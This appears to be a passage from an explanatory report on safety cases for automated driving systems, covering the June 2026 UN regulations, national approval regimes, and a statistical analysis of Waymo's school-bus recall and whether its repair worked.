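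Outsiders can look for missing claims more easily in Aurora's diagram than in Waymo's list of criteria. Waymo reveals more about who makes decisions and what they can decide. Neither publication includes the evidence, so the public can judge how the argument is structured but not whether the evidence supports it.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum made the safety case central to an international approval system by adopting two regulations. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States and China.

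UN News reported that manufacturers have to run an audited safety management system that covers the ADS from design to the end of its life. They submit a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. They also have to show that each test environment is credible, so they can't present a million simulated bus encounters without evidence that the simulated lamps appear to the camera as real ones would. Once the cars are in service, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

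The rules contain few numerical pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, which reviewed the draft before adoption, describes the performance requirements as qualitative, for example that the driving "shall not cause a collision". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the texts relied more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests.

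One argument for assessing the safety case as a whole is that it has to cover the developer's actual ODD, whereas a fixed test with a published bus, distance and speed would soon produce cars that are excellent at passing that test. However, the result depends heavily on who assesses the safety case. One authority might accept one missed bus in 200 and another might allow only one in 10,000, and both could say they had applied the same regulation.

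Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because a car approved too leniently in one country can then be accepted in others. Switzerland asked whether the draft's provision on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries receiving an approved vehicle. Britain replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. The receiving country therefore depends on that authority's expertise.

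In October 2026 Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain also raised the possibility of new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The European Commission proposed measurable criteria for reportable events and a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The San Francisco power cut is a good argument for both the remote support requirements and the recovery plan.

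Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July that gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. The official guidance on interpreting it will come later, possibly being adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Some authorities could therefore receive their first applications before they have this guidance.

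In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. That is about right, because an approval will mean only that one authority found the argument for a system's safety convincing.

### Who reads the case in Europe, China and America

In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. The current consolidated text of the European Commission's 2022 regulation dates from March 2026.

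Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical requirements for approval in Britain. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds domestic rules on vehicle authorisation, operator licensing and supervision in use. As of July, the government still had to write much of the secondary legislation needed to implement the Act.

China told the UN working group in January that its national regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions. More detail leaves assessors less room to disagree, though it also gives developers more fixed tests to aim at.

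The United States has no federal equivalent. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no federal regulation yet covers the ADS. The global regulation does not change this by itself, because each country decides what to adopt through its own process, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write the UN text into its rules.

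NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs reports that comments are open until 31 July 2027. In 2021, Waymo proposed a firmer approach, in which manufacturers would certify their own detailed safety cases as the first step of a phased system. California has gone further than the federal government by requiring developers to prepare a safety case. A developer may therefore face a demanding review in California even though no federal official has to approve its safety case.

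### Objections to relying on safety cases

People trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised safety cases for this and argued that GSN's tree of separate claims can encourage it. In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues accept that their own tables might have the same weakness. To address this, they add a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where the writers record the alternatives and why they rejected them.

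Recording rejected objections is better than nothing, but the list can look much the same whether the objections were weak or the writers were stubborn. A reviewer can learn more by checking whether counter-arguments have changed anything. If they have delayed releases, shrunk the ODD or led to new tests, somebody is taking them seriously, but if a hundred entries have changed nothing, they are probably there for show. A company could also pay a separate team to find defeaters and judge it by how many lead to changes.

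An outside assessor who depends on developers for work also has a financial conflict of interest, since a developer who dislikes the assessment can hire someone else next time. Defenders of this arrangement reply that companies also pay their financial auditors, and that few public authorities have enough engineers to do the work alone. The draft UN text that Sidley reviewed partly addresses the conflict by letting authorities demand demonstrations, audits and extra tests for themselves. As a simple further protection, the authority could choose the assessor and bill the developer.

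Independent review becomes even harder when different companies are responsible for different parts of the vehicle. The British government and its approval agency have looked at approving an ADS as a separate product, which a supplier could then sell to several carmakers. This could avoid repeated assessments, but they warn that it could leave legal responsibility unclear and that companies might withhold information from each other. In the bus example, one company might hold the evidence that the vehicle detects uncertainty, while another holds the evidence that it can wait safely.

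Secrecy is a harder objection to answer because some of it is legitimate. A rival could learn much more from Waymo's training data or planning code than from how often its cars fail around buses that are loading, which is what the public most needs to know. Confidential review by a regulator solves part of the problem, and the European Commission has proposed confidentiality rules for sharing monitoring data. But outsiders then have to trust the regulator's assessment. Publishing the claims, targets, results and unanswered defeaters would let them check it while the code stays private.

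Then there is sheer size. Suppose a case rests on 1,000 pieces of evidence and a reviewer has time to examine 60, chosen at random. If 5% of them are defective, the reviewer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

If only one is defective, the chance of finding it is 6%, and it might be the braking test that half the argument depends on. A reviewer can therefore use random sampling to judge whether the developer is generally careless, but is unlikely to find a single fatal error that way. To find one, the reviewer should pick the claims whose failure would hurt people soonest and trace a few of them back to the raw logs.

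These objections are good reasons for a regulator to treat the developer's conclusion as the start of the review, but none of them shows that the regulator would do better without a safety case. Crash totals are available only after people have been hurt, and a fixed test covers only the conditions it includes.

### Language models as drivers and as authors

Because SimLingo, the research vision-language-action model, takes instructions from passengers, the bus branch of its safety case would need another sub-claim, that the car refuses when a passenger says "go round it, I'm late". Passengers can phrase that request in too many ways for a developer to test them all.

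If a developer also offers the model's own explanation, such as "waiting because the bus may be loading", as evidence that the model detected the uncertainty, the experiments by Uber's AV Labs are a defeater for that argument. The developer would have to answer it with similar tests at school buses.

If an end-to-end system has no list of objects to inspect, the first two sub-claims may be impossible to test separately. The reviewer can instead run the same approach with the lamps visible, hidden and off. Japan raised the wider problem at the UN in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It cited limited visibility into decisions, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding a crash's cause, and proposed considering requirements specific to such systems.

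The Netherlands suggested almost the opposite later that month. Its proposed AI management system would regulate how a company handles data, training and changes, without requiring AI tests for each product or a new approval for each model update. Good processes are worth auditing, and approving every minor update from scratch would be slow. But a process audit can't show that an updated network still stops for buses, so any such system would need to keep a set of behavioural tests that every update must pass.

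Language models can be used to write safety cases as well as to drive cars. Given a GSN pattern and a folder of test reports, a model can fill in the pattern much faster than an engineer. But it can also write a fluent sentence linking a test to a claim that the test doesn't support, and faster drafting worsens the problem of size. Using a model to look for flaws in the case is more promising, because a person can check a proposed defeater quickly and loses only a few minutes on a bad one.

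A reviewer can measure how well such a tool works by planting mistakes. Suppose engineers hide 20 mistakes in a copy of the safety case, such as a result from an old software version, and the tool finds 16 of them. It also finds 40 genuine mistakes. If it catches 80% of both kinds, the case had about 50 genuine mistakes and about 10 remain. More probably remain, because the mistakes engineers think of planting are likely to be easier to find than the ones they made without noticing.

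## Checking after release that repairs worked

A safety case covers only the software, streets and laws its writers knew about. In August 2025 Waymo released new software that made some of its cars set off again in front of school buses that were loading. The company released a repair in November, but its cars kept passing buses as they loaded. A year later, federal regulators were still asking whether the repair had worked.

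### What to watch in service

Every important claim in a safety case needs a safety performance indicator, a measurement that could reveal when the claim stops being true. Suppose the claim is that a fleet illegally passes fewer than 1 in 5,000 loading buses, and the fleet meets 4,000 of them a week. At exactly that rate, the company would expect 0.8 illegal passes a week. Four or more in one week would happen by chance only about once in 110 weeks, so four is a reasonable threshold for reopening the safety case. A single illegal pass in which a vehicle nearly hits a child should also reopen it.

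| What to watch | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | A child within 3 metres of a moving car while the lamps flash | Children the car didn't detect |
| Traffic violations | Illegal passes per loading bus | Passes where the car misread the lamps |
| Reports from police and schools | Citations from cameras on buses | Buses without cameras |
| Remote help | Answers that the video later contradicts | Cases where the car never asked |
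| Changes in roads or law | New bus stops, lamp patterns or service areas | Changes nobody told the company about |

A car that wrongly classifies a stopped school bus's lamps as off will record passing the bus as legal. The company should therefore review every case in which a car passed a stopped school bus, however the software classified the lamps.

Bus routes also change. *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts* (Aldis, 2026) reports that Austin's school district moved its high-school stops to shared hubs for the 2026–27 year. If several buses load at one hub, tests with a single bus no longer cover the situation.

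When a failure reopens the safety case, engineers have to find the claim it contradicts and every other claim that depends on the same evidence. If a car stopped for a loading bus drives off because its software classifies it as blocking someone, it might also drive off when stopped for a crossing guard. The operational design domain (ODD) should exclude both situations until new tests support the claims that the car handles them safely.

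### Who has to report what

American companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA and file a recall when they find a safety defect. A car that passes a loading school bus without hitting anything can fall outside the crash-reporting order. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of a media report.

NHTSA can demand more once it is investigating. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which software the car was running in each incident, and what the remote helpers did. It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020. These are the right questions, but the public may never see the answers. Failing to answer can cost a company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million.

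Much of the public evidence comes from one school district. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Austin installed cameras on all its school buses in 2016. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that reports from Atlanta depend on people seeing the cars break the law. Robotaxis will therefore seem worse in a city with bus cameras than in a city without them.

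Austin's tickets cost $300 each, which matters little to a company that sells half a million rides a week. Koopman suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a fleet to stop operating or to avoid the situation it handles badly.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus that had its red lamps flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children who were getting off. The agency thought earlier incidents were very likely, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

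| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an evaluation. |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a repair on all affected cars. |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks Waymo about 19 violations that Austin's school district has documented. |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a loading bus in Austin after a remote helper's wrong answer. |
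| 19 January | Another car passes a bus in Austin while children wait to cross. |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation. Austin has now counted 23 violations. |
| 6 November | NHTSA closes its evaluation and opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. |

Education Week (2026) gives the count of 23. The 19 January case comes from Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, which summarises a report in The Verge and gives a total of 24.

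Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way. The repair made waiting for the bus more important than clearing the way.

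Waymo's monitoring found an event on 22 September that the company later identified as the first caused by this fault. Waymo decided on a repair 38 days later and finished installing it on 17 November, 56 days after the event. Every affected car had the new software by the time the company filed the recall, but this 100% completion rate doesn't show whether the repair worked.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Axios reported that Waymo declined, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. In early December the district let Waymo's engineers run tests with its buses in a parking lot. Waymo updated the software again a couple of weeks later, and more violations followed, according to School Transportation News.

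### One repair, several faults

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault behind its recall. By early December, schools in Austin and Atlanta had counted at least 25 violations. Some of these violations may not have led to citations, but others probably had different causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's six cases began in May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed for the fault.

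The fault in the recall affected cars that had stopped or were stopping, but videos described by NewsNation show some cars not stopping for the bus at all. Koopman makes the same objection in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo explained the Atlanta video differently, saying the car couldn't see the lamps or the stop sign. In January, a car stopped correctly and then followed a helper's bad advice.

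Waymo could therefore have fully repaired the fault covered by the recall while its cars kept passing school buses for other reasons. To find out, an assessor needs to know the cause of each incident and the software version the car was running. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of the first 19 violations came after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, since Waymo didn't finish installing the new version until 17 November.

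### Did the repair fail?

NHTSA opened the recall query because a majority of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. But the period after the repair was much longer than the period in which the faulty release was in wide use, so most incidents could have come after the repair even if it reduced the failure rate. Suppose a fleet met 2,000 loading buses a week for 10 weeks before a repair and illegally passed 20 in total, then met 4,000 a week for 30 school weeks afterwards and passed 30 in total. Then 60% of the violations came after the repair, even though the failure rate fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000. The fleet would still miss a target of 1 in 5,000.

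NHTSA presumably has the numbers for this calculation, because it asked Waymo for the number of encounters. The public doesn't even have the number of incidents, because the agency marked the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The school districts' counts don't match the majority NHTSA reported. The districts recorded at least 25 violations by early December and fewer than ten over the next few months. NHTSA may have incidents from Waymo's records that the districts didn't record, or it may count differently, since its definition includes passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm.

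Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is fairly strong evidence of improvement in Austin, where the district recorded about six violations in the four months after the November repair. At that pace, it would have recorded about seven more in the roughly five school months between mid-March and early November, and the chance of recording none would be about one in 1,000.

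But the claim doesn't show whether the software improved or the cars met fewer loading buses because Waymo or the district changed its routes. A lack of citations also means little in cities where few buses have cameras. The query covers roughly three quarters of Waymo's fleet, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, so an assessor should ask whether the remaining cars behave the same way. NHTSA had announced no result by early December 2026.

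### Were the cars worse than human drivers?

Waymo said in December 2025 that its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. He compared Waymo's rate in Austin, 24 violations for 200 cars (12%), with a rate of about 1% for human drivers, based on some 7,000 citations.

Harris (2026) used 25 violations, about 100 Waymo cars and 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin, and concluded that Waymo was 65 times worse. The two estimates cover nearly the same violations and differ mostly because each author counted a different number of vehicles. Many cars in greater Austin rarely go near one of the district's buses.

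Both estimates also leave out how far each car drives. NHTSA's figures from October 2025, two million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 cars, imply about 1,000 miles per Waymo per week. An ordinary American car covers perhaps 250. Adjusting for this cuts Koopman's ratio from 12 to about 3, and Harris's from 65 to about 16. Waymo still does worse on both, but miles are only a rough measure of encounters with loading buses, because a taxi working downtown at 8 am probably meets more of them per mile than a commuter's car.

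Koopman also argues that people learn from tickets, because about 98% of ticketed drivers in Austin didn't get a second one that semester. This is a weak argument. If only 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, about 99% of those ticketed would avoid a second even if they had learned nothing from the first.

On 12 January, the Waymo and five vehicles driven by people passed the same bus. Human drivers break this law too, but we can't tell how often from the NTSB's account, because it doesn't give the number of drivers who stopped.

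A fair comparison would use complete video from a random sample of bus stops. Reviewers would count the drivers who were required to stop and had enough room to pass, and how many of them passed. They would do the same for Waymo's cars on the same streets at the same hours. Suppose 1 in 200 human drivers passed. Waymo's 24 violations would match that rate if its cars had met 4,800 loading buses, but if they had met only 480, Waymo's rate would be ten times higher. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass illegally before deciding on the recall, so the company could publish its half of this comparison now.

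Koopman judges the cars against a careful and competent driver, who would stop in the same situation. His case for keeping them away from buses therefore doesn't depend on his ratio.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a repaired car fails in fewer than 1 in 5,000 encounters with loading buses. This takes about 3 × 5,000 = 15,000 encounters without a failure, by the same calculation as for deaths. One failure raises the requirement to about 23,700 encounters, and two raise it to about 31,500. The company should set the number of encounters in advance, because it can't claim 95% confidence if it keeps testing until the result looks good.

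In January 2026 Waymo told a television station that its cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week. If that meant 3,000 a week, the fleet would have 15,000 encounters in five weeks. But Waymo didn't say how many of those buses were loading, and passing a parked bus with its lamps off doesn't test whether a car waits when it should.

The failures and the encounters must also come from the same places. Austin had at least four violations in the roughly seven school weeks between the November repair and late January. Dividing four by 21,000 encounters nationwide understates the failure rate. It gives about 1 in 5,250, which is close to the target, but the four are only the failures Austin knew about, and Austin had about a fifteenth of the fleet. If it also had a fifteenth of the encounters, the rate there was about 1 in 350. Even if the cars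 met 9,000 loading buses a week nationwide, it was about 1 in 1,050. These are rough estimates, but they make it unlikely that the November repair alone met the target.

Testers would struggle to stage 15,000 encounters, which would take 375 days at 40 a day. Staged tests are better for rare combinations, such as a loading bus with an ambulance approaching from behind. The parking-lot tests in December could help with recognising lamps, but tests in a lot without traffic would probably not have triggered the fault behind the recall, which also depended on how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour.

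A simulator can run 15,000 encounters overnight, but if they are all variations on 20 recorded buses, they provide little evidence of how the vehicle will respond to a different bus. The 95% figure applies only if the encounters are a fair sample of those on the road, and simulated ones seldom are. Simulation also leaves out the remote helper, unless the company has real staff take part. A regulator could reasonably accept simulation and staged tests as grounds for a limited return to service, then require the 15,000 real encounters before lifting the remaining limits.

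### Why a repair can break something else

Many of a learned network's decisions share the same internal numbers, so retraining it on school buses can alter how it treats other vehicles.

Retraining a network to fix one mistake can cause another. Suppose a car waits behind an object if the object's score exceeds 1. The score is 0.4 times the object's resemblance to a bus, measured from 0 to 1, plus 0.5 if it has flashing lamps. A loading bus has a resemblance of 1 and flashing lamps, so it scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the car wrongly passes it. Retraining on missed buses raises these weights to 0.55 and 0.65, so the bus now scores 0.55 + 0.65 = 1.2 and the car waits. But the score of a yellow recovery lorry with flashing lamps and a resemblance of 0.8 rises from 0.82 to 1.09, so the car now also waits behind every such lorry, perhaps in a fast lane. Developers can reduce such side effects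 by mixing old examples into the retraining data, but they can't include every situation the old network handled well.

In the August release, a change in one part of the software caused a failure elsewhere. The filing doesn't say whether the changed prediction software was a neural network, so the failure can't be firmly attributed to machine learning. Koopman suspects a move to end-to-end learning, but calls this speculation.

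A patch can also fit only the reported cases. Suppose engineers have video of 25 violations. They could use 15 to repair the software and leave the other ten with a separate team for testing. If the new version handles all 15 but only six of the ten, it has learned those 15 scenes better than the rule. The separate team should also change each scene, for instance by moving the bus to another lane or hiding one of its lamps.

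### Regression tests, phased release and staying away

A regression test checks that new software still does what the old version did correctly. A higher total score can hide new failures. If the old version passes 9,900 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one passes 9,930, the company may have fixed 60 and broken 30. Engineers need to examine those 30 before release, especially any that involve children. If the repair changes how the car responds to stopped school buses, the test scenarios should include roads with a median, where the car may lawfully continue.

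In a phased release, a company gives new software to a few cars first. This catches frequent failures quickly but rare ones slowly. If 5% of a fleet meets 200 loading buses in a week and the new software fails at 1 in 50, the chance of at least one failure that week is 98%. If it fails at 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 18%. Waymo had deployed the August release widely by mid-September, about a week before the first event it later linked to the fault.

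Until there is enough evidence that a repair works, a company can keep its cars out of situations where the problem occurs. Waymo did this on freeways in the spring of 2026 but refused to do it around Austin's school buses. The school district had asked it to stop driving during hours that add up to more than eight a day, including both rush hours. If Waymo had agreed, some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who have more injury crashes. Even so, Fulton County commissioner Robb Pitts, a strong supporter of driverless cars, suggested a temporary halt during school loading times, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

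Waymo had less disruptive options that would have kept most of its service running. Koopman points out that school districts publish their stops and times and that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, so the cars could have avoided particular streets for a few minutes. They could also have treated every stopped school bus as loading until it moved, or carried safety drivers during school bus hours. Safety drivers would also have let Waymo gather data on how the repaired software handled school buses while someone was there to brake.
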